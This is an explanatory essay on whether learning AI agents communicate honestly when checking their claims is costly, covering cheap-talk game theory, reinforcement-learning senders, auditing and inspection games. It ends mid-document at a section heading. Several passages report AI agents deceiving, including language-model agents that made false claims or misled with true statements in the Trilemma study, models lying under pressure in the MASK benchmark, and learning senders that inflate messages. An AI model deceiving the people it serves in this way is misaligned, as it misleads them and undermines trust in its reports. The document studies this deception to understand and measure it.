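# Whether learning AI agents come to communicate honestly when verification is costly

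## What honesty, auditing and convergence mean between learning agents

Honest communication between AI agents is a problem of hidden information. One agent knows a fact, another has to make a decision that depends on it, and the two benefit from different actions. Economists have long studied this problem in people, but many software agents learn their behaviour by trial and error, so nobody decides in advance whether they will tell the truth.

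Suppose one agent sells datasets and another buys them. The seller has gone through ten thousand labelled images and knows whether the labels are clean or full of mistakes, but the buyer has seen none of them. The seller writes "the labels are clean", and the buyer decides whether to pay the full price. The buyer could first hire experts to relabel a few hundred images, but that costs money, and if it did this for every purchase, it might as well label its own data.

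The seller here is the sender and the buyer is the receiver. The condition of the labels is the state, and the line of text is the message. Relabelling a sample is an audit, a check on whether the message was true. An audit can be perfect or have some error, since a sample of a few hundred images can miss a bad batch. The audit cost is what the buyer pays for each check, and the penalty is what the seller loses when an audit exposes a lie, perhaps a deposit. Messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be checked are called cheap talk.

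The bias, b, measures how far the seller's interests diverge from the buyer's. Suppose the quality of the data, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and the buyer chooses the size of its order, y. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which the receiver (here the buyer) loses (y − θ)² and the sender (here the seller) loses (y − θ − b)². The buyer does best with y = θ and the seller with y = θ + b. If the quality is 0.6 and the bias is 0.1, the buyer should order 0.6, but the seller would like it to order 0.7.

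An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. It need not be a good outcome, and there may be several. In Garrido-Merchán's smallest example there are two equally likely states, and both agents earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 if it does not. Without messages they earn 0.5 on average. With two symbols whose meanings they agree on, they earn 1. Babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, is also an equilibrium, because the receiver can't gain by using uninformative messages and the sender can't gain by making ignored messages informative.

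### True, informative, believed, deceptive

Ordinary talk about honesty often doesn't distinguish between whether a message is true, whether the receiver learns from it, whether the receiver believes it, and whether the sender means it to mislead. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) separates lying from deception by what each requires. A lie requires only that the message have an accepted meaning. If a message means that the state is in some set, and it is not, the message is a lie, whatever anyone concludes from it. Deception requires a receiver with beliefs. A message deceives if some other message would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth, which with two states means putting more probability on the actual one. A sender therefore cannot deceive a receiver who ignores all messages, even by lying.

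Suppose a seller always writes the opposite of what it found, and the buyer has worked this out. Every message is false but fully informative, because the buyer can infer the truth from it. Sobel proves that swapping the messages in any cheap-talk equilibrium, and changing the receiver's reading to match, produces another equilibrium with the same actions in the same states. So when agents invent their own symbols, a message can't be called a lie until the meaning of the symbols is fixed. Agents that write English already share a meaning, and an honest message is one that says what the sender believes to be true under that meaning.

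Auditing breaks the symmetry between truthful and inverted messages. Sobel's swap works because the payoffs do not depend on which message the sender picks, but they do once literally false text is penalized. A seller who inverts the truth is then penalized on every audited sale and a truthful seller never is, even though both give the buyer the same information.

True statements can mislead, and an audit cannot show them to be false. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering. A seller palters if it truthfully writes that an award-winning team labelled the images, knowing that the team did poor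 work on this batch. Relabelling the images would show the buyer that the data are bad, but not that the statement is false.

Language-model agents, which are large language models that pursue a goal by exchanging messages with other agents, often paltered in one experiment. To palter is to mislead without saying anything false. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had personal agents staff a project for four simulated employees. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employee refused to work with a particular colleague. They had instructions to keep such things private, but the other agents kept pressing them for reasons. The experimenters set no explicit payoffs, audited nothing during the exchange and did not let the agents learn from the outcome. Of the 135 agents on open-weight models that pursued their employee's preference, 41 made false claims. Another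 66 made no specific false claim but presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason. An auditor who measured honesty by counting false statements would have missed these 66, well over half of the misleading agents. The experiment covered a single scenario, and the authors do not claim that the rates carry over to others.

The distinction also changes what a penalty does. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender that faces one penalty for lying and another for deceiving. A higher penalty for lying makes the sender's reports less slanted but noisier, so the receiver's beliefs become less precise.

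In the last case, the seller inspects carelessly, writes "clean", believes it, and is wrong. By the usual philosophical definition this is not a lie, because a liar has to believe the statement is false. Under the same definition, a true statement can be a lie. In a Sartre story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He is sure this is false, but the comrade is there.

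So a test of honesty needs the sender's belief as well as the state. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put a language model under pressure to misstate a fact, then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief, and a statement that contradicts it as a lie. They count a belief that contradicts the facts as inaccurate, not dishonest. Among models of early 2025, accuracy rose strongly with training compute but honesty did not. The method covers only outright falsehoods, so it misses paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements.

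Intention is the hardest of these notions to apply to a machine. A simple learner may be just a table of numbers, and saying that it means to mislead can add little to the observation that misleading messages were rewarded and so became frequent. Taraz and colleagues leave intent out of their labels and ask whether an agent systematically tries to bring about a false belief. Their models' written reasoning shows why they were wary of labeling intent. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 acknowledged beforehand that the claim was false, and 18 of those then argued themselves out of that doubt.

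### Learning from payoffs

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, in which actions that brought more reward become more frequent. The seller can do this by keeping a value estimate, which is its guess at what a message earns, for each message in each state. After every sale, it moves the estimate for the message it sent a fraction of the way towards the payoff it got. For example, if its estimate for writing "clean" about bad data is 4, the sale brings 10 and the fraction is a tenth, the new estimate is 4.6. The seller mostly sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

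Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probability of sending each message, without estimating each message's payoff. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes the simplest version, REINFORCE, as increasing the weight of actions that led to a positive reward and decreasing it otherwise. In practice, programmers often subtract the payoff the agent expected, so that a message becomes more likely only when the result is better than expected. If the policy is a neural network, the update changes all the network weights that fed into the choice.

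Learning can also happen across a population, where successful strategies spread because others copy them. The usual model is the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(u − ū), in which x is the share of agents using a strategy, u its payoff and ū the average payoff. Sellers that exaggerate become more common as long as exaggerating earns more than the average. Individual learning rules can produce similar dynamics. Garrido-Merchán recounts a theorem of Börgers and Sarin that one simple reinforcement rule, run with ever smaller steps, follows the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. Q-learning, a standard method that learns by estimating the value of actions, also comes close to the equation, but with an extra exploration term that makes behaviour more random.

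None of these learning rules contains a term for truth. If a sender becomes honest, it does so because honesty brought it more reward with the receivers it happened to meet, and those receivers may be learning too.

### Settling, settling on average, and cycling

When two agents learn from each other, each adapts to a partner that is also changing, so their strategies may not converge, or settle. Garrido-Merchán works through several small games. In one, each player earns 3 if both choose one action and 1 if both choose another. Under fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to how often the other has taken each action in the past. Both players immediately choose the better action and stay with it.

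The same rule never settles in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The players switch between heads and tails in longer and longer runs. After twenty thousand steps the overall frequency of heads is 0.5025, very near the equilibrium value of one half, but the play itself has not converged. At any given moment each player's move is entirely predictable, and an alert opponent could exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, strategies that follow the replicator equation cycle around a closed loop forever. Under multiplicative weights, a common step-by-step learning rule, they spiral away from the equilibrium, though their average still converges. In games that are neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative, even the average may fail to converge.

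This matters for auditing because a buyer gains from checking when the seller lies, and a seller gains from lying when the buyer does not check. Suppose an experiment ends with an average lying rate of 25 per cent. Each seller may lie a quarter of the time, or long honest spells may alternate with spells in which almost every seller lies. In the second case, the average understates the risk to a buyer who arrives during a dishonest spell. The reward curve may not show which is happening. On the rock-paper-scissors loop, the average payoff is zero throughout, which looks just like convergence on a plot. A better check is to measure how much an opponent could gain by responding perfectly to the current strategy.

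### Measuring honesty

The simplest measure is the share of messages that are false. Another is mutual information, which counts in bits how much a message reduces uncertainty about the state. They can disagree completely. Suppose half of all datasets are clean, so that there is exactly one bit to learn, and the buyer knows the seller's habits:

| Seller's habit | False messages | Information | Buyer's correct guesses |
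|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 0% | 1 bit | 100% |
| Always inverts | 100% | 1 bit | 100% |
| Always writes "clean" | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| Truthful about clean data, writes "clean" for half of the bad data | 25% | 0.31 bits | 75% |

The seller in the bottom row is probably the most realistic. When it says "clean", it is right two times in three, so a sensible buyer partly believes it and is therefore deceived when the data are bad.

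The last column assumes that the buyer uses what it hears, which has to be tested when the agents are learning. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what another agent does. They used REINFORCE to train pairs of agents on small games with payoffs redrawn at random each round. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged free, unaudited messages, and then acted. By the usual measures the agents had learned to talk, since a sender's message predicted its own next action, with a score of 0.202 in the smallest games.

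The experimenters then scrambled the channel, replacing each message with a random symbol. The score hardly changed, at 0.198. They also changed messages one at a time and observed the other agent's action. Changing a message had almost no effect on that action in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest, which shows that the agents were signalling but mostly ignored each other's signals.

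This happened because each agent chose its message and its action from the same inner layers. Those layers had learned to sort situations by the action they called for, and the messages reflected that sorting. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages a separate network, the score fell to 0.028. The receivers lost little by ignoring the messages, because the payoffs they could see already revealed most of what the other agent would do. A buyer that cannot see the data has more reason to pay attention, and Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this failure is common. But their result means that a trained seller's messages can track the truth even if honesty never increased its reward, and an experimenter who credited the audits for that honesty would be wrong.

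Switching the channel off is a poor test because neural networks often perform badly on any unfamiliar input, including silence. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message and measuring the response. The same problem arises with language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) reports experiments in which similar overall gains from such a channel could come from components with opposite effects, and only controlled comparisons between messages could separate those effects.

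## What agents learn to say when no message can be audited

A seller who is never audited faces no penalty for lying, so if its messages still carry information, the reason must be how the buyer responds to them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information a biased sender can convey without audits when both agents are fully rational. Researchers have since tested learning algorithms in the same game and close variants of it.

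This game has the same dataset seller and squared losses as before. The buyer wants an order of θ, the quality of the data, and the seller wants an order of θ + b. Quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Exact reporting is not an equilibrium in this game. Suppose the bias b is 0.1 and the buyer takes every report at face value. A seller with data of quality 0.5 then reports 0.6. If the buyer starts subtracting 0.1 from every report, the seller does better by reporting 0.7, and if the buyer subtracts more, the seller exaggerates more.

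Vaguer messages can remain credible, because a seller who exaggerates gets a larger order than it wants. Suppose each message reveals only which interval the quality lies in, and the buyer orders the midpoint of that interval. A seller whose quality θ is exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between their messages, or sellers just beside it would switch. That seller wants an order of θ + b, so θ + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) reduces this condition to θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b, where the θs are successive boundaries. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it.

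The lengths of the intervals must add up to 1, which limits how precise the messages can be. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1). Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so there can be at most two. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The seller in effect writes "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the buyer orders 0.15 or 0.65. A seller with quality 0.2 would like an order of 0.3 but gets only 0.15. Writing "above 0.3" would get it 0.65, which is worse.

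The same arithmetic gives the best equilibrium at other levels of bias. The last column is the fall in the buyer's expected loss, compared with hearing nothing:

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Shortest and longest interval | Fall in buyer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 and 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.53 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 27% |
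| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0% |

If the messages are in English, the seller in these equilibria can be perfectly honest, writing "above 0.3" only when that is true. The bias only makes the buyer's information less precise.

The theory does not determine which equilibrium the agents will play. Babbling is always one, and wherever N intervals are possible, so is every smaller number. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, both agents expect to do best with the finest partition, but this does not explain how they would reach it. Wolitzky describes a later argument that also favors the finest partition. At b = 0.1, a seller with worthless data wants an order of 0.1. Under babbling the buyer orders 0.5, and the seller would rather prove that its data are worthless and get an order of 0. In the two-interval equilibrium the seller gets an order of 0.15, which it prefers to 0.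 But the argument depends on what rational agents would find credible, and a learning algorithm learns only from its past payoffs.

### Negotiators who kept quiet

The best-known early experiment with self-interested learners had a negative result. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two neural networks divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each network knew how much it valued each kind of item but not how much the other did. They took turns making offers, and both got nothing if they failed to agree within a limit of between four and ten turns. The experimenters trained them with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and varied the payoffs and the communication channel. A selfish agent earned the value of its own items, while a prosocial agent earned the sum of both agents' values. In the cheap-talk condition, the agents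 could not see each other's offers and could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not audited.

Selfish pairs got 75 per cent of the best possible joint reward with the symbols and 77 per cent with no channel at all. Prosocial pairs got 99 per cent with the symbols and 95 per cent without. Cao and colleagues then trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from the transcripts. It guessed the second mover's values correctly 81 per cent of the time in prosocial pairs but only 25 per cent of the time in selfish pairs, where chance was 20 per cent. Most of the selfish agents' messages were one symbol repeated. The selfish agents bargained successfully when they could see each other's offers, but an offer is binding, so that channel is not cheap talk.

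Cao and colleagues took the result as evidence that language needs cooperation. They also thought it agreed with the theory, which they read as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. But the theory allows communication at some finite biases. At a bias of 0.05, for example, the best equilibrium still removes four fifths of the buyer's loss.

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested this by increasing the conflict between two agents in steps. In the game, the sender sees a target on a circle and sends one symbol, and the receiver picks an angle. The receiver's own target lies b degrees away from the sender's, and each agent's loss is the distance between the chosen angle and its own target. At b = 0° the agents want the same thing, and at 180° any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. A receiver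 that guesses at random costs each agent 90° on average, so a lower loss means that the symbol conveyed information.

The agents communicated information roughly in proportion to the interests they shared. Their combined loss rose steadily with the bias, and communication was negligible by 120°. These figures come from the best of 100 training configurations at each of seven bias levels, averaged over five runs. They therefore show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce partial communication under partial conflict, but not that it usually does. The agents generally did not settle on one policy, though their losses stayed fairly steady.

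Information could also reach the receiver against the sender's interest. When Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the symbols with a continuous number, the receivers did much better. At biases of 120° and 150°, the best receivers came close to hitting their own targets, while the senders lost more than the 90° they would have lost by staying completely silent. The researchers call this manipulation and reserve "communication" for exchanges that benefit both agents. Training had failed to teach these senders to hide what they knew. This complicates the study of honesty, since a sender can be informative without having been rewarded for it.

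The same researchers also reran the negotiation game, and their results suggest a different reason for the silence. In their version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, whether or not the symbol channel was open. They could not reproduce the more even split that Cao's group had seen with symbols, even after consulting that group. They then gave each agent a simpler channel for revealing or hiding each part of its offer. The second agent revealed much of its offers, but the first hid everything because it was already winning and could only lose by sharing information.

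So the researchers changed how the game ended. Instead of sending a special signal to accept an offer, an agent now had to make the same offer itself, which was hard without knowing what the other had proposed. Without a channel, both agents now did badly. With the arbitrary symbols, the selfish agents learned to communicate and both earned more, although they left much of the possible reward unclaimed. Communication had failed in the original game because one of the agents had nothing to gain from it, not because the agents were selfish.

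### Two learners who reach an equilibrium

Neither the negotiation game nor the circle offers an exact equilibrium to compare the agents with. Condorelli and Furlan (2023) therefore returned to the original game in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*. They gave the sender six possible states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and six messages, and gave the receiver eleven possible actions. Each agent learned from its own table of value estimates, like the dataset seller's. Neither remembered earlier rounds, so the sender could not build a reputation. The researchers did 1,000 runs at each of 101 bias levels from 0 to 0.5, with no audits.

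Every baseline run settled, most of them on an equilibrium. In the rest, an agent could have gained at most about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response. The messages carried less information as the bias rose, as the theory predicts. They conveyed almost nothing above a bias of 0.3, where babbling is the only equilibrium in this version of the game.

The theory was less accurate in predicting which equilibrium the agents would reach. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the best equilibrium, or the second best when the sender was close to indifferent between the two. At smaller biases they did worse than they could have. With only six states, the smallest amount by which a sender can overstate the quality is 0.2, so complete honesty remains an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1. The agents were completely honest only when the bias was almost zero, and moved to less and less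 informative equilibria as it grew. The final version of the paper, from 2024, therefore limits its claim to intermediate levels of bias, where it reports a match with the best equilibrium or the next one down.

In one variation, low states were more common than high ones, and at some levels of bias the learning receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, while the sender earned more. A rational receiver could never do this badly. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suggest that the receiver may have had several equally good actions to choose from.

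### A learner facing a perfect reader

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a model in which only the sender learns. The example is a rental platform such as Airbnb, whose algorithm suggests prices to many hosts. The hosts work out how to interpret the suggestions faster than the platform updates the algorithm, and no single host tries to train it. The receiver in the model therefore always knows the sender's current policy and takes the best action given that policy and the message.

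The sender uses Q-learning, and updates its value estimates as the dataset seller does. If Q(x, m) is the estimate for message m in state x, the rule is:

Q(x, m) ← (1 − α) Q(x, m) + α u

Here u is the payoff and α is the learning rate, set to 0.05 in the simulations. The sender then picks messages with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(x, m)/τ). The temperature τ controls how much a difference in value matters. If one message is worth 0.01 more than another, then at a temperature of 1 the sender chooses between them almost at random. At 0.01 it prefers the better one by about 2.7 to 1, and at 0.0001, where the simulations end, it practically never picks the worse one. The sender also picks a message at random with probability ε, which ends at one in a thousand.

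The researchers ran the game with no bias and 21 states, 1,000 times from babbling and 1,000 times from full honesty, and every run settled. They measured the outcome as a share of the attainable surplus, which is the gain from full revelation over babbling. Runs that started from babbling ended with between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent of this surplus. Runs that started from full honesty ended with between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent, and none kept all of it.

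Babbling is unstable because small chance patterns in the sender's messages reinforce themselves. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often when quality is low, the receiver learns to respond to it with a slightly lower action. That response suits the sender only when quality is low, so the sender begins to use the message more often at low quality and less often at high quality, making it a clearer signal of low quality.

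The same pressure limits which policies learning can settle on. Calvano and colleagues prove that, when there is no bias and exploration is small enough, the final policy must meet three conditions: states that share a message are consecutive, the middle state has its own message, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state. In the 21-state game, the worst policy that meets these conditions has groups of one, two, three and four states on either side of the middle, and it preserves 98 per cent of the surplus. The worst outcome in the simulations matched this figure exactly. As the number of states grows, this minimum rises towards 100 per cent.

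### Why exploration blocks full honesty

A sender that has no reason to mislead anyone and starts out fully honest still becomes less honest, because it experiments with other messages. Suppose it tells the truth 90 per cent of the time and otherwise sends a random message. A message of "0.1" may then be noise, so the receiver moves its estimate towards the overall average of 0.5 and chooses 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. If the true state is 0.1, the best choice for the sender is also 0.1. Sending "0.05" instead leads the receiver to choose 0.095, which is much closer. The sender therefore learns to exaggerate, downwards for low states and upwards for high ones. Near the ends of the scale it runs out of more extreme messages, so several states end up sharing the same one.

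By the end of training, exploration is too rare to make this worthwhile. But the groups formed early are also equilibria, and the sender can get stuck in them. When the researchers lowered the temperature very slowly, the sender nearly always escaped and reached full revelation.

A little random error can help both sides when the sender is biased. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, studied rational agents whose channel occasionally replaces a message with a random one. They too found that full revelation becomes impossible. But when the sender's bias b is 0.1 and one message in 126 is replaced, there is an equilibrium with three intervals instead of two, and the receiver's expected loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. Noise raises the action that follows a low report, which is what a sender biased upwards wants, so the sender has less reason to exaggerate. The gain is small,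 and the agents get it only if they assign messages to intervals in a particular way.

### Endless inflation

When Calvano and colleagues gave the sender a bias, the sender never settled. They prove that it has no chance of settling at any equilibrium once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 in their game).

The two-interval equilibrium at b = 0.1 shows why. It needs only two messages, but the sender has 21. The sender uses the other 19 only when exploring at random, which happens equally often in every state, so the receiver learns nothing from them and chooses 0.5. A sender in state 0.4 wants exactly 0.5 but gets 0.65 in equilibrium, so it switches to one of the spare messages and the equilibrium breaks down. The sender could instead keep all 21 messages in use, as synonyms for "low" and "high", but these would then diverge in meaning through the same process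 that destroys babbling. One synonym happens to drift slightly lower, and senders in low states start to prefer it, which separates it further from the others.

In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender instead cycled through a pattern that the researchers call an escalator. It kept using the same message, or the same few messages, for states at the top of the scale. For states below a cutoff, it kept switching to messages it had been using for higher states, because it always wants a slightly higher action. Eventually the sender sent the lowest message only when exploring, and the receiver read that message as 0.5. The sender then began using it for states near the middle, and the cycle continued.

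This changing language carried more information than the best equilibrium, and over 1,000 runs both the sender and the receiver earned more on average than they would have in that equilibrium. The condition 2bN(N − 1) < 1 does not rule this out, because it limits only equilibria. The escalator is not an equilibrium, since at any moment the sender could gain by changing some of its messages. But the sender finds these gains only gradually, and the receiver reinterprets the language before the sender can exploit them in full. The sender's slowness therefore works a little like commitment, which means being bound to a rule even when breaking it would bring a gain.

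All of this depends on a receiver that is never out of date. Calvano and colleagues show that their theory also holds for a receiver that learns, provided it learns faster than the sender. They did not study a receiver that lags behind, but they suspect it would get less information and the language might collapse into babbling.

### Why one study found rest and the other did not

Condorelli and Furlan's agents settled at biases where Calvano's group proved that settling is impossible. The number of states doesn't explain this, because the proof also covers the six-state game once the bias exceeds 0.1, and the two agents settled throughout the range from 0.1 to 0.3.

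A more likely cause is how the receiver responds to messages that nobody uses. In one equilibrium of the six-state game with a bias of 0.175, the sender uses one message for states 0 and 0.2, which the receiver answers with 0.1, and another for the four higher states, which the receiver answers with 0.7. In state 0.4, the sender's ideal answer is 0.575. An answer of 0.5 would be closer to this than 0.7 is, so the equilibrium lasts only if the receiver doesn't answer any unused message with 0.5.

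Calvano's receiver knows the sender's policy, and the sender never stops exploring, so the receiver treats every spare message as noise and chooses 0.5. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver doesn't know the policy and has only a table of past results. The last results before a message fell out of use may have led it to a quite different answer. Exploration then fades to zero, so the sender never sends the message again and the receiver's answer to it stays the same. In Condorelli and Furlan's runs with extra messages, the receiver's responses to redundant messages gave the sender no reason to use them.

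Whether the receiver learns from experience or simply knows the policy seems to matter, and so does whether exploration ends. Exploration is probably more important, since Calvano's result holds even when the receiver learns quickly. Noukhovitch's agents chose messages at random throughout training, often with a bonus for staying random, and they did not settle either, which fits this explanation. But nobody in these studies changed one feature at a time. A run with two learners and a small, permanent amount of exploration would test the explanation directly.

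The studies also differ on whether a designer should slow the decay of exploration. In Condorelli and Furlan's game, slower decay brought the agents closer to the best equilibrium. In Calvano's study, slower decay lowered the sender's payoff when the sender was biased and led to full honesty when the sender was unbiased. Someone who deploys such an algorithm without knowing how far its interests diverge from its users' cannot tell how quickly exploration should decay. Permanent exploration can keep agents changing their strategies, and audits can do the same by setting off cycles.

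### Whether an inflating language is honest

Suppose the dataset seller is on the escalator, and qualities 0.30 and 0.35 both lie below the cutoff. The seller with quality 0.30 has just started using the message that used to mean 0.35, and the seller with quality 0.35 still uses it. A buyer who knows this reads the message as 0.325 and is off by 0.025 in either case. In the two-interval equilibrium, the seller with quality 0.35 truthfully writes "above 0.3", and the buyer orders 0.65. The buyer is then off by 0.30, much more than with the inflated message, even though the seller was honest.

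In the basic version of Calvano's model, the symbols have no fixed meaning, so the inflated message is not a lie. But a buyer that still interpreted the symbols by last month's meanings would be deceived repeatedly, mostly in the seller's favour. The same messages can therefore inform a regular customer while misleading a newcomer.

A shared vocabulary might slow the drift. Calvano and colleagues also ran versions in which each message had a natural reading, and either the sender incurred a small penalty for departing from it or some receivers took messages literally. They report that the sender came to favour the natural vocabulary and that the overall patterns stayed the same. They give no figures, so it is hard to tell how much a biased sender still inflated its messages.

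English words keep their meaning when a seller's policy changes. A seller who writes "the quality is 0.35" after measuring 0.30 has made a false statement, even if every buyer knows how much to subtract. By the standard of shared meaning, the escalator in English is informative but dishonest, and it harms buyers who do not know how much to subtract.

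## How the cost of an audit sets the rate of lying

A buyer can audit a seller's claims to find out how far the seller exaggerates, rather than guess. But each audit costs money, so the buyer will audit only if it expects to find enough lies, and the number of lies depends on how often it audits. Game theorists call this kind of conflict an inspection game.

Suppose 60 per cent of the items the dataset seller now offers are good and the rest are bad. The buyer gains 5 from a good item and loses 5 on a bad one. A seller with a good item always says "good". A seller with a bad item can either lie or admit that the item is bad, in which case there is no sale and neither side gains or loses anything. An unaudited lie earns the seller 4. If the buyer audits and finds the lie, it refuses the item and the seller loses 6. An audit costs the buyer k and is never wrong.

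At least while audits are cheap, the only equilibrium is for the seller to lie some of the time and the buyer to audit some of the time. If the buyer audited every claim, nobody would lie, and the buyer would be paying to check honest sellers. If it therefore stopped auditing, every seller with a bad item would lie, and the buyer would want to start again.

### Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs

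Let x be the probability that a seller with a bad item lies. Out of 100 items, 60 are good and 40x are bad items with a false label, so the false share of all "good" claims is 0.4x/(0.6 + 0.4x). An audit saves the buyer 5 when the claim is false and nothing when it is true. The buyer is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the expected saving equals the cost:

5 × 0.4x/(0.6 + 0.4x) = k

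Multiplying out gives 2x = 0.6k + 0.4kx, so x = 1.5k/(5 − k). If sellers lied more often than this, the buyer would audit every claim and lying would no longer be profitable. If they lied less often, the buyer would audit nothing and every seller with a bad item would lie.

The seller's payoffs determine the audit rate. If the buyer audits a share a of "good" claims, a lie earns the seller 4(1 − a) − 6a = 4 − 10a on average, while admitting that the item is bad earns 0. The seller is indifferent between the two when a is 0.4, so the buyer audits 40 per cent of "good" claims.

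Since the buyer is indifferent, its average payoff is the same as if it never audited, which is 3 − 2x per item offered.

| Audit cost k | Sellers of bad items who lie | False share of "good" claims | Audit rate | Buyer's payoff per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 10% | 40% | 2.67 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 20% | 40% | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 64% | 30% | 40% | 1.71 |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | up to 40% | 1 |
| 3 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 1 |

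At k = 2 every seller with a bad item lies, so the false share can't rise further. An audit is then worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 to the buyer, so at any higher cost the buyer never audits. It still buys everything, because its gains from good items outweigh its losses from bad ones.

In the standard version of the game, citizens may commit a crime and inspectors may check on them. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the equilibrium crime rate as k/r and the inspection rate as g/p. k is the cost of an inspection, r is the inspector's reward for catching a criminal, g is the gain from crime, and p is the criminal's loss from being caught. The same formulas apply to the seller and buyer. The share of "good" claims that are false is k/5, and the audit rate is 4/10, where 10 is the difference in the seller's payoff between getting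 away with a lie and being caught.

The seller's payoffs do not appear in k/r, so a heavier penalty does not change the rate of lying. Suppose the penalty rises from 6 to 16. A lie now earns 4 − 20a, so the seller is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the buyer audits 20 per cent of claims instead of 40. The buyer audits less, but at k = 1, 37.5 per cent of sellers with bad items still lie and the buyer still earns 2.25. If instead the penalty stayed at 6 and an unaudited lie earned 9 rather than 4, the buyer would audit 60 per cent of claims and sellers would lie just as often.

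Ishikawa and Fontanari trace this result to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who used the game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. A driver commits the fallacy by treating the chance of a speeding ticket as a fact of nature, like the chance of rain, when an opponent sets it in response to how people drive.

The paradox depends on who receives the penalty. In the example, the seller loses 6 but the buyer does not receive it. If the 6 is instead a deposit that passes to the buyer, finding a lie is worth 11 to the buyer instead of 5. At k = 1, the lying rate then falls from 37.5 to 15 per cent, and with a deposit of 16 it falls to 7.5 per cent. A penalty reduces lying in this equilibrium only if it gives the auditor more reason to audit. These rates hold only at equilibrium, and agents that learn by trial and error may keep circling around them.

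### What changes when the buyer commits

Suppose the buyer commits in advance to auditing slightly more than 40 per cent of "good" claims. Lying then loses the seller a little on average, so every seller with a bad item admits it. Out of 100 items, sellers call 60 good, and the buyer audits 24 of those and finds nothing wrong. The buyer earns 3 − 0.24k per item.

At k = 1 this comes to 2.76, compared with 2.25 without commitment. The audit rate has hardly changed, but lying has fallen from 37.5 per cent to zero. The buyer even audits less overall, because there are fewer "good" claims to check when sellers don't lie. Without commitment, there are 75 such claims per 100 items and it checks 30 of them. An uncommitted buyer can't get the same result by choosing to audit a little more, because it would have no reason to audit once lying stopped, and the sellers know this.

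Commitment also makes much more expensive audits worthwhile. A buyer that never audits earns 1, while a committed buyer earns 3 − 0.24k, which stays above 1 until the cost of an audit, k, reaches about 8.3. An uncommitted buyer would never pay that much, because an audit can prevent a loss of only 5. For the committed buyer, 24 audits at a cost of 8 each come to 192 and keep out 40 bad items that would have cost 200.

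The general condition for deterrence follows from the same arithmetic. Let g be what an unaudited lie earns compared with telling the truth, p the penalty, and a the audit rate. (This p is only the penalty, while Ishikawa and Fontanari's also includes the lost gain.) A lie earns (1 − a)g − ap on average, which is negative when

a(g + p) > g

That is, the audit rate times the sum of the gain and the penalty must exceed the gain. The cost of an audit and the share of good items determine whether deterrence is worthwhile, but they don't affect how much auditing it requires, since neither appears in the condition. Under commitment, a heavier penalty does help the buyer, whoever receives it. With a penalty of 16, the buyer needs to audit only 12 of every 100 items, and auditing remains worthwhile until k is about 16.7.

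*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, describes this as leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it before the other side moves. Economists had already used this idea in models of contracts.

### Deciding in advance what to check

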